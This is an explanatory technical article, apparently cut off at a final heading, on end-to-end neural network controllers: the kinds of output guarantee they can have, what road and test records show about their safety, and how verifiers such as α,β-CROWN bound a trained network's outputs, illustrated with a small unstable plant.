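# End-to-end deep learning controllers and guarantees on their outputs

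## What is an end-to-end learned controller, and what could be guaranteed about its output?

An end-to-end learned controller is a neural network that maps a machine's sensor readings, often camera images, directly to actions such as a steering angle or a set of motor torques. Engineers train the network from data instead of writing rules by hand, and they cannot tell from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) what it will do on a new input. An output guarantee is a proved statement about the network's actions for every input in a stated set. Researchers in control theory, machine learning and formal verification (the study of how to prove properties of programs) have developed several kinds of guarantee, which differ greatly in how much they establish about the machine the network controls.

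### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system that a controller acts on the plant. It may be a car, a drone or a patient receiving a drug. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the plant as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

The index k counts time steps, x is the state (the properties of the plant that affect its future, such as position and speed), u is the action, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Sensors produce a measurement y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)), where v is sensor noise. The policy π turns that measurement into an action, u(k) = π(y(k)). For a car that steers by camera, y is an image, and h represents the whole process that turns a street into pixels.

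The plant and controller form a closed loop because each action changes the plant's next state, and so the controller's next measurement. If a steering network makes an error, the car ends up somewhere it would not otherwise have been, which changes the network's next input, whereas a photo classifier that mislabels one picture does not change the next picture it receives.

In an end-to-end controller the policy is a neural network. The simplest sort, a feedforward network, passes its input through a sequence of layers. In the formulation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

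z(i) = σ(W(i) z(i−1) + b(i)),

where z(0) is the network's input, W(i) is a matrix of weights, b(i) is a vector of constants called biases, and σ is an activation function. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(s, 0), is a common choice of σ. The last layer often has no activation. A ReLU network of this kind is a piecewise linear function: flat pieces that meet at kinks, possibly millions of them.

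Two training methods dominate. In imitation learning, engineers record observations, each paired with the action an expert took. The expert may be a person or a slower controller. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights until its actions are close to the expert's.

In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions in a simulator or on the real machine and receives a numerical reward at each step. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward.

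Neither objective contains a hard limit on what the network may do. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the system being controlled, as "none intrinsic".

### End-to-end and modular control

The older design splits the work into stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes modular driving systems, in which a perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities. A planning module uses these estimates to generate a trajectory, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can inspect the data passed between stages, and can debug or replace one stage without changing the rest.

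The interfaces between modules are also the weak point. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may do well on detection scores that have little to do with planning, while the planner works from a summary that has lost information the sensors captured. End-to-end training optimises the whole mapping for the driving task, but it also removes the interfaces where an engineer would naturally attach a requirement. A rule such as "never plan a path through a detected pedestrian" needs a list of detected pedestrians, which a network that turns pixels into a steering angle need not produce.

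In the narrow sense, which matters most for output guarantees, an end-to-end learned controller is a single trained network that maps raw or nearly raw sensor input to actions, with no hand-designed stages in between. The term is now also used more loosely. Guan and colleagues apply it to systems that keep structured intermediate representations and output waypoints or whole trajectories, as long as training couples the parts around the final driving behaviour. If a separate controller follows the network's waypoints, a proof about the waypoints does not cover the steering.

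### A small control problem

A plant whose state is a single number is enough to show what the different guarantees are worth:

x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + u(k), with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The state x must stay between −2 and 2 at every step. With no action, it grows by half each step, much as a balanced stick falls faster the further it leans.

Once x exceeds 2, no permitted action can bring it back. The strongest correction, u = −1, makes the next state 1.5x − 1, which is larger than x whenever x is larger than 2. Starting from 2.5, the state grows to 2.75, then 3.125, then about 3.69, even with the strongest correction at every step. By symmetry, no permitted action can bring x back once it falls below −2.

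From any state between −2 and 2, the controller can keep the system within that range. The action u = −0.5x is never larger than 1 in size there, and it gives x(k+1) = x(k), so the state stays where it is. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system in the set, so the range from −2 to 2 is control invariant. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) defines the maximum such set as all the starting states that permitted actions can keep within the constraints forever. In this problem, that set is the entire required range. If the requirement were −3 to 3, a state of 2.5 would satisfy it now but would be certain to violate it later.

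The difficulty also arises in real systems. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, gave the general argument that a bounded action can offset only a bounded amount of growth, so an unstable plant far enough from equilibrium keeps diverging under any controller. One of Stein's examples was the Saab JAS-39 Gripen, an aircraft unstable by design, which crashed on landing in an early test flight in 1989. Official conclusions were still pending when Stein wrote, but media reports blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

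A network with two hidden neurons solves the small problem:

u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1).

When x is within 2/3 of zero, this policy outputs −1.5x and the next state is exactly zero. Farther out, it applies its maximum output toward zero. Starting from 1.9, the state falls slowly at first, to 1.85 and then 1.775, and reaches zero at the eighth step. If the state starts at exactly 2, it stays there. This policy is easy to analyse because the network's input is the state itself. If the input came from a camera pointed at the plant, the network would receive x as thousands of pixel values.

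### A range that holds by construction

One output guarantee requires no analysis of the weights at all. The designer ends the network with the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and never passes either value. If the lowest permitted action is l and the highest is h, the layer

u = (h − l)/2 · tanh(z) + (h + l)/2

maps any number z into the permitted range. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) uses this form for all the algorithms it compares, and *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm of that name, applies tanh for the same purpose. The bound holds for every input and for every setting of the weights, including those of a network that nobody has trained.

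The alternative to tanh is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. It gives the same range but hampers training. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), on an underwater robot that follows pipelines, points out that clipping reduces the gradient (the signal used to adjust the weights in training) to zero for every sample beyond the limit, while tanh keeps it above zero. However, the tanh curve is almost flat where z is large, so the random noise that reinforcement learning adds to try out new actions hardly changes the action there, as *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) describes. The same paper mentions that a simulator may clip actions itself. In that case the bound is part of the simulator and no longer applies when the network is moved to another machine.

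For the small plant, u = tanh(z) keeps the action within its limits but does not protect the state. If x is 1 and a badly trained network outputs 0.9, the next state is 2.4. No allowed action can bring the state back from there, even though every action the controller takes satisfies the guarantee. At x = 2, only u = −1 keeps the state in range, and tanh comes close to −1 without reaching it. A designer who uses tanh therefore has to aim for a slightly smaller set, such as −1.9 to 1.9, where an action of size 0.95 is enough to keep the state inside.

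### Stronger guarantees

Five kinds of guarantee, in rising order of what they establish about the machine, look like this for the small plant.

| Guarantee | Example of a statement |
|---|---|
| Fixed range of outputs | u lies between −1 and 1 for every input |
| Permitted set that depends on the input | for every x from −2 to 2, the network's u keeps 1.5x + u between −2 and 2 |
| Limit on sensitivity | a change of 0.1 in x changes u by at most 0.15 |
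| Closed-loop safety for a finite time | from any start between −1 and 1, x stays between −2 and 2 for seven steps |
| Safety or stability for all time | from any start between −2 and 2, x never leaves that range; or, from any start strictly inside it, x also tends to zero |

The set of permitted actions can depend on the input x and shrink as the danger grows. For example, at x = 0 every action from −1 to 1 is permitted, at x = 1 only actions from −1 to 0.5 are permitted, and at x = 2 only −1 is. A projection layer inside the network can enforce such a set by moving any forbidden output to the nearest permitted one.

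A limit on sensitivity usually takes the form of a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. The two-neuron policy has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. The policy u = −0.4x has a constant of only 0.4, and its actions never exceed 0.8 in size for x between −2 and 2, so it has the narrower range and the lower sensitivity. It is still unsafe, because under it the plant becomes x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k), and a state that starts at 1 reaches 1.95 after seven steps and 2.14 after eight. A correct proof of safety for seven steps from this state would therefore not show that the eighth is safe.

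A guarantee in one row of the table therefore does not necessarily imply the one below it. A sensitivity limit restricts how much the output can change when the input changes, but not which values the output takes, so a policy can meet the limit and still act in the wrong direction. Restricting the output to a permitted set, however, can establish the guarantee in the bottom row, given the right set and a plant model. If the network's action keeps the next state between −2 and 2 whenever the current state is in that range, a state that starts in the range stays there at every later step.

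*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Whenever the current concentration is within the safe limit, the network must choose a dose whose peak rise, added to that concentration, stays within the limit. An automated verifier checks that the network meets this condition. A separate proof, verified by the proof-checking software Rocq, shows that the condition keeps the concentration within the limit after any number of doses, under a simple model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug.

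Output properties chosen without considering the plant can fail to keep the system safe. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype compressed its rule table into 45 small ReLU networks that choose among five turn advisories. Most verification work on these networks had checked single decisions, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is dead ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) added a model of how the two aircraft move. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system, and still found encounters that ended in a collision.

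Safety also does not imply stability. The policy u = −0.5x holds every state exactly where it is, so a state that starts safe stays safe forever, but a state of 1.9 never gets closer to zero. Proofs that either property holds for all time usually rely on a function of the state, either a Lyapunov function for stability or a control barrier function for safety.

### What a guarantee has to specify

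Every output guarantee needs an input set and a property. Liu and colleagues write the guarantee as an implication that the output f(x) belongs to a set Y if the input x belongs to a set X. A guarantee about the closed loop also needs a plant model. The requirements listed in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include the starting states, dynamics, admissible perturbations, time step, number of steps, goal set and unsafe states.

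The proof holds only under the listed assumptions, and small errors in them can have large effects. If the small plant's true growth factor is 1.6 instead of 1.5, the point of no return moves from 2 to about 1.67, so a model error of 7 percent removes a sixth of the safe range. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

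A worst-case guarantee covers every case the assumptions allow. If the small plant is also subject to a disturbance of at most 0.1 per step, the largest set in which the controller can keep the state, whatever those disturbances are, shrinks to −1.8 to 1.8. If the disturbance instead follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, the controller cannot be certain to keep the state in any bounded set, and over unlimited time the state will leave with probability one. Only a probabilistic guarantee is then possible, and it must specify a time span.

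A probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each time step or to the whole trajectory. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level of safety as meeting each constraint with at least a given probability at each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter formulation, in which the whole trajectory stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a 1,000-step run is safe throughout only about 37 percent of the time.

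Proof-search methods also differ in reliability. A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness slightly more strictly, also requiring any counterexample the method reports to be genuine.

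Many sound methods give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every true output and usually some impossible ones. If the true outputs of a network run from −1 to 1 and the computed set runs from −1.2 to 1.2, the method cannot confirm that the outputs stay within the limit of 1, even though they do. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that in a closed loop, the network's outputs influence its next inputs, so an overly wide set at one step makes the set at the next step wider still.

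## What can end-to-end controllers do today, and what does testing show about their safety?

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a network with one hidden layer of 29 units that steered a van using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image. The van followed a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., 2016), learned to steer from about 72 hours of recorded human driving. It had about 250,000 parameters (weights and biases), and in road tests in New Jersey it steered without human help about 98 percent of the time. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn et al., 2016) describes a network of about 92,000 parameters that was trained to turn camera images and joint readings into motor torques, and a robot used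 it to screw caps onto bottles. These early networks were end to end in the narrow sense, while many of today's far larger systems keep at least one hand-designed stage.

### Driving

Tesla switched from hand-written driving rules to a single neural network for city streets in 2024 and completed the switch at the end of September that year, according to Fortune (2025). The system uses only cameras to see the road. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has said that modular code was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Elon Musk has said that version 15 of Tesla's software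 will have ten times as many parameters as the current model, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026), but this does not give the absolute size.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, trains its driving system end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data and outputs trajectories. The training signal passes through the whole model, but the model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which engineers can check. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour fast enough to run in the car. It also uses reinforcement learning in simulation to improve the system's driving. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory.

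Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends this design on the grounds that it is hard to see how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a high bar favours the company with the most driverless miles.

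Research systems vary widely in size. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents a camera-based planner with 79.9 million parameters and compares it with planners of about 4 billion and 10 billion. Almost 98 percent of the 79.9 million belong to a pretrained vision component that stays fixed, and training on driving trajectories adjusts only about 1.4 million. *PixelPilot* (2026) starts from Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that handles images and text, trains it on labelled driving data to describe scenes and predict trajectories, and then applies reinforcement learning.

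PixelPilot's developers test it in two ways that give very different evidence. In an open-loop test, the network predicts a trajectory from recorded sensor data, and the score is the distance in metres between that trajectory and the path the recorded car took. In a closed-loop test, run here in the simulator CARLA, the network drives the car and must respond to the results of its own errors.

The small plant shows that a controller can score well in open loop and still be unsafe in closed loop. Suppose an expert uses u = −0.5x, which holds the state constant, and all the recorded states lie between −1 and 1. A network that has learned u = −0.4x differs from the expert's action by at most 0.1 on this data. In closed loop, however, this is the unsafe policy from the first section, and the state slowly grows past its limit.

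### Robot arms, legged robots and drones

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the red block", and outputs robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual structure as a vision component, a large language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the actions. Some models also receive the robot's joint positions. Most models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

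The decoder determines the form of the model's outputs. Some decoders divide each action into numbered bins and choose a bin the way a language model chooses a word. If the robot accepts only these bins, the range of its actions is fixed by construction, as with the tanh layer. Other decoders output continuous values. A model may output a sequence of future actions from one observation, which makes motion smoother but delays feedback. On the small plant, an error of 0.1 in the observed state would grow to about 0.5 over four steps of such a sequence, because each step multiplies it by 1.5.

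Kim and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on Open X-Embodiment, a collection that Li and colleagues put at about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Across 29 tasks, they reported a success rate 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters. OpenVLA is close to end to end in the narrow sense, although it outputs movements of the robot's hand and leaves the motor torques to a conventional controller.

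Legged robots and drones often use much smaller networks and rely more on separate perception software. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a teacher policy with perfect terrain data. A second network learned to imitate it using only the robot's body and joint readings and terrain heights from a map that separate software builds. The four-legged robot completed an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people.

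Swift, a racing drone that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A separate perception system estimates the drone's position and speed, and the policy network receives these estimates rather than the camera image. The network has two small hidden layers and outputs thrust and rotation rates. Most of the races Swift lost involved a collision.

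These results measure how well the machines do a task. A success rate over a few hundred attempts provides little information about rare failures. The only large body of evidence on rare failures comes from cars.

### The road record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's published data, they were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95 percent, with about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. The reduction in injury crashes was 96 percent for those between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent for front-to-rear ones.

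Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using reports it must file with the federal government. The human benchmark comes from police records in the same cities, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human drivers' injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, and acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study used data from four cities between 2021 and 2024 and that, despite the lower overall rate, Waymo crashed more often than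 human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

This is strong evidence that a largely learned driving system can be much safer than the average human driver on city streets. It is weaker evidence about the safety of end-to-end networks, because the record reflects the whole system, including the lidar, radar, detailed maps and trajectory checks.

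Tesla's system is closer to a pure end-to-end controller, but its safety record is harder to interpret because a human driver supervises the consumer version, so crash figures reflect the car and the driver together. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly active, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Over the same period, the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent, which may explain part of the increase.

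### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars do well on average but have failed repeatedly in one unusual situation. In June 2026 the company recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

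On November 5, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways on November 11. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

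Waymo said that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the injury-crash figures would not include them even if those figures covered freeways. The trajectory checks did not keep the cars out of the closed lanes. Such a check can enforce a lane closure only if some part of the system has recognised the closure.

### What a clean test record proves

The strength of a failure-free record can be calculated. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

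(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 percent. If failures occur at a constant rate, T hours without one give a bound of 3/T per hour.

In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.9 notable incidents per million miles. A driver with the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, would have about a 24 percent chance of covering the same distance without one. A notable incident may not mean the same thing as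 an injury crash, but the comparison shows that 380,000 miles without an incident is too short a record to establish that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

Under civil aviation's much stricter target, failures that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence through testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one machine and 34 years for 10,000 machines, all running nonstop. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, their 271.3 million miles amount to about 13.6 million hours, less than half a percent of 3 billion.

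The calculation also assumes that every trial tests the same system. After a software update, the earlier trials count only if engineers have reason to believe that the update did not make failures more likely. This is hard to establish for a neural network because retraining can change the output for any input. Waymo continually retrains its models, so the results from its 271.3 million miles are an average over many versions of the software.

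Even an update meant to fix a known fault may not work. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of actual use. The three cars that entered the same closure on November 5 encountered the same problem, so they do not count as three independent trials.

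A flaw that testing misses can cause frequent failures when conditions change. Suppose a network controls the small plant correctly except when x is between 1.9 and 1.9004, where it outputs +1 instead of a value near −1. The next state is then about 3.85, and no permitted action can bring it back. An engineer tests single steps from random states between −2 and 2. Each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the flaw, so 10,000 tests have a 37 percent chance of missing it. If the machine later starts only from states between 1.9 and 1.91, it fails on 1 start in 25, although the network has not changed. An output guarantee for every x from −2 to 2 would have ruled out the flaw.

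### Guarantees by training method

Whether a training method provides such a guarantee depends largely on what the designer knows in advance. In their October 2026 survey, Schoellig and colleagues compare methods by the knowledge they require and the closed-loop guarantees they can support. Some of their entries are simplified below.

| Method | Knowledge required | Closed-loop guarantee |
|---|---|---|
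| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward and a definition of states and actions, but no plant model | None intrinsic |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The same, with optional structure for a learned plant model | Safety through Lyapunov functions, barrier functions or safety filters; or soft constraints |
| Imitation learning | An expert to copy, human or automatic | Constraints hold despite copying errors, through safety margins or projection |
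| Gaussian processes (plant models that estimate their own uncertainty) | Assumptions about the plant's dynamics and the noise | Constraints hold with a stated probability; stability |
| Controller design directly from data | A linear plant, or known building blocks for a nonlinear one | Stability, from a set of starting states that can be computed |

"None intrinsic" means that training alone provides no guarantee. A designer can still add one, for example by proving a property of the trained network or by attaching a safety filter. Most of the survey covers controllers that measure the state directly, so the guarantees it describes do not automatically apply to controllers that work from camera images.

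We can check the entry for imitation learning on the small plant. The two-neuron policy from the first section moves a state of 1.9 to 1.85. A network that copies this policy with an error of at most 0.05 and respects the action limits therefore keeps every state that starts between −1.9 and 1.9 inside that range. The proof needs a plant model, an expert with a known safety margin, and a bound on the copying error at every state in the range. Demonstrations of human driving or household tasks do not provide any of these by themselves.

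Engineers also seem to leave out simple protections when they replace a conventional controller with a learned one. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined 62 controllers built in Simulink, a graphical engineering tool. Half were conventional and half used AI, mostly reinforcement learning. Components that enforce constraints, such as blocks that cap a signal, were largely missing from the AI controllers, although practitioners surveyed for the study expected to find them. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that safety measures have moved from visible components into training, where engineers cannot easily trace them. The controllers came from open-source collections, including vendor examples and competition benchmarks, so commercial products may differ.

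## Can the range of a trained controller's outputs be computed?

An engineer can still examine a network after training, whatever protections the training left out. A verifier is a program that takes a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs and a limit on the outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set breaks the limit. A single input that breaks the limit, called a counterexample, disproves this. The verifier doesn't need a plant model, so its result applies to each of the network's decisions separately.

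In principle, a computer can find the exact output range of any ReLU network on a box of inputs. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising such functions under linear constraints) finds its largest and smallest values. But n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns, and practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking them all.

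### Three bounds on one small network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1,

and suppose the output must never exceed 2.5.

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower limit l and an upper limit h through the network layer by layer. If W⁺ holds the positive weights of a layer, W⁻ the negative ones and b the biases, then the limits on the layer's sums are

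lower = W⁺l + W⁻h + b, upper = W⁺h + W⁻l + b.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are sound, but 4 is above the limit of 2.5, so they don't prove that y stays within it. They are loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x₂. The first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once.

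CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, preserves some of that dependence. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it, then works backward from the output until the bound is a linear formula in the network's inputs. If a neuron's input s lies between −2 and 2, the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU runs from 0 at s = −2 to 2 at s = 2, so ReLU(s) ≤ s/2 + 1. For the whole network this gives

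y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which brings the bound down from 4 to 3. That is still too high, and no other choice of lines would help, because each neuron already has the lowest possible line.

Splitting on the signs of the two sums gives four cases, and y is linear in each.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or zero | positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
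| positive or zero | negative | x₁ + x₂ | at most 2 |
| negative | positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | at most 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. Of the three methods, only splitting proves that y stays below 2.5.

### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the verifier computes a quick bound, and if that fails to prove the property, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each half. It stops splitting a half once the bound there proves the property. In the example, after a split on the sign of x₁ + x₂, the negative half needs no further work because y is then just ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which interval arithmetic shows is at most 2. Only the other half needs a second split, which leaves three cases to check instead of four. In a network with thousands of neurons, this pruning can cut the running time from centuries to seconds.

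The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, and the two-neuron policy from the first section shows what the Greek letters do. The policy is

u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1),

and for x between −2 and 2 its true range is −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −3 to 3.

The α is a slope. Any line αs with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(s) or touches it, so the verifier is free to choose the slope that gives the best result. To bound u from above, it needs a line below the first ReLU and a line above the second, and these give

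u ≤ 2 − α + (0.5 − 1.5α)x.

The bound is 3 when α = 0, no better than interval arithmetic, but falls to 5/3 when α = 1/3, where the x term vanishes. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient steps, much as training does for weights.

The β brings in what the verifier learns from a split. Suppose it looks at the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off. The policy is then u = −1.5x, which can be as large as 3 if x may be anywhere from −2 to 2. But the first neuron is on only if 1.5x + 1 is at least zero. Adding a nonnegative multiple of that quantity can only raise the bound, so

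u ≤ −1.5x + β(1.5x + 1).

With β = 1, the right-hand side equals 1. The output u is 1 when both neurons are off and −1 when both are on. The second neuron can't be on while the first is off, because its input is always 2 less than the first's. So u never exceeds 1, and by symmetry it never falls below −1.

This proves the fixed range, the weakest guarantee in the first section's table. The same tool can also prove the next guarantee, that the action keeps the next state between −2 and 2, if an engineer adds a final layer that contains the plant model and outputs 1.5x + u.

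For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input range instead of the neurons. Before attempting a proof, they also run an attack that follows the gradient toward a violation, because one counterexample rules out a proof.

The 2026 results of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, show roughly how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, used an attack followed by CROWN with optimised slopes, and never split. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Splitting explains only part of the gap, since α,β-CROWN has other refinements too.

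### Encodings for general solvers

Verification can also be turned over to solvers that engineers built for other problems. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a neuron's input s lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then y = ReLU(s) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ hz, y ≤ s − l(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1.

These constraints force y = s when z is 1 and y = 0 when z is 0. The solver searches over the values of z, which amounts to splitting on neurons. If z can take fractional values, then for l = −2 and h = 2 the last two constraints add up to 2y ≤ s + 2, the upper line CROWN uses. Tight values of l and h help the solver a great deal, so α,β-CROWN first computes them by bound propagation. It passes only its smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver.

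Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) expresses the problem as a logical formula. Each neuron adds a condition with two cases, joined by "or": its input is nonnegative and it outputs that input, or its input is negative and it outputs zero. The solver looks for values that meet every neuron's condition, with an input from the input set and an output that violates the limit. If there are none, the property holds. NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, also records the combinations of neuron states it has ruled out. In the two-neuron policy, once it finds that "first off, second on" is contradictory, it could skip every later case that contains that combination. This saves little with two neurons but can remove large parts of the search in a deep network.

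### Zonotopes and star sets

Set-based methods compute a shape that contains all the possible outputs. One such shape is a zonotope, the set of points formed by adding fixed directions to a centre, with each direction multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Several neurons can share one of these numbers, so a zonotope can represent dependence between neurons, which a box can't.

In the first example, let x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, with both between −1 and 1. The zonotope method replaces the first ReLU with a sloped band,

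(e₁ + e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2,

where the new number e₃ covers the gap between the ReLU and the line. The second ReLU becomes (e₁ − e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2. Their sum is e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches CROWN's. The lower one is worse than that of interval arithmetic, which knows that a sum of ReLUs is never negative, and so tools often run several kinds of bound and keep the best.

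A star set allows arbitrary linear constraints on the numbers e₁, e₂ and so on, and it can represent a ReLU exactly. Each time the set crosses a neuron's zero point, the method cuts it into two stars, one for each side. In the example, this produces the four cases in the table above, which together give the exact range from 0 to 2. However, the number of stars can double at every neuron.

PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, while NNV and nnenum use star sets. When a property is false, the exact star method can return every input that violates it, whereas most verifiers return only one. An engineer retraining the controller may find the full set more useful than a single input.

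### Why no method is fast on every network

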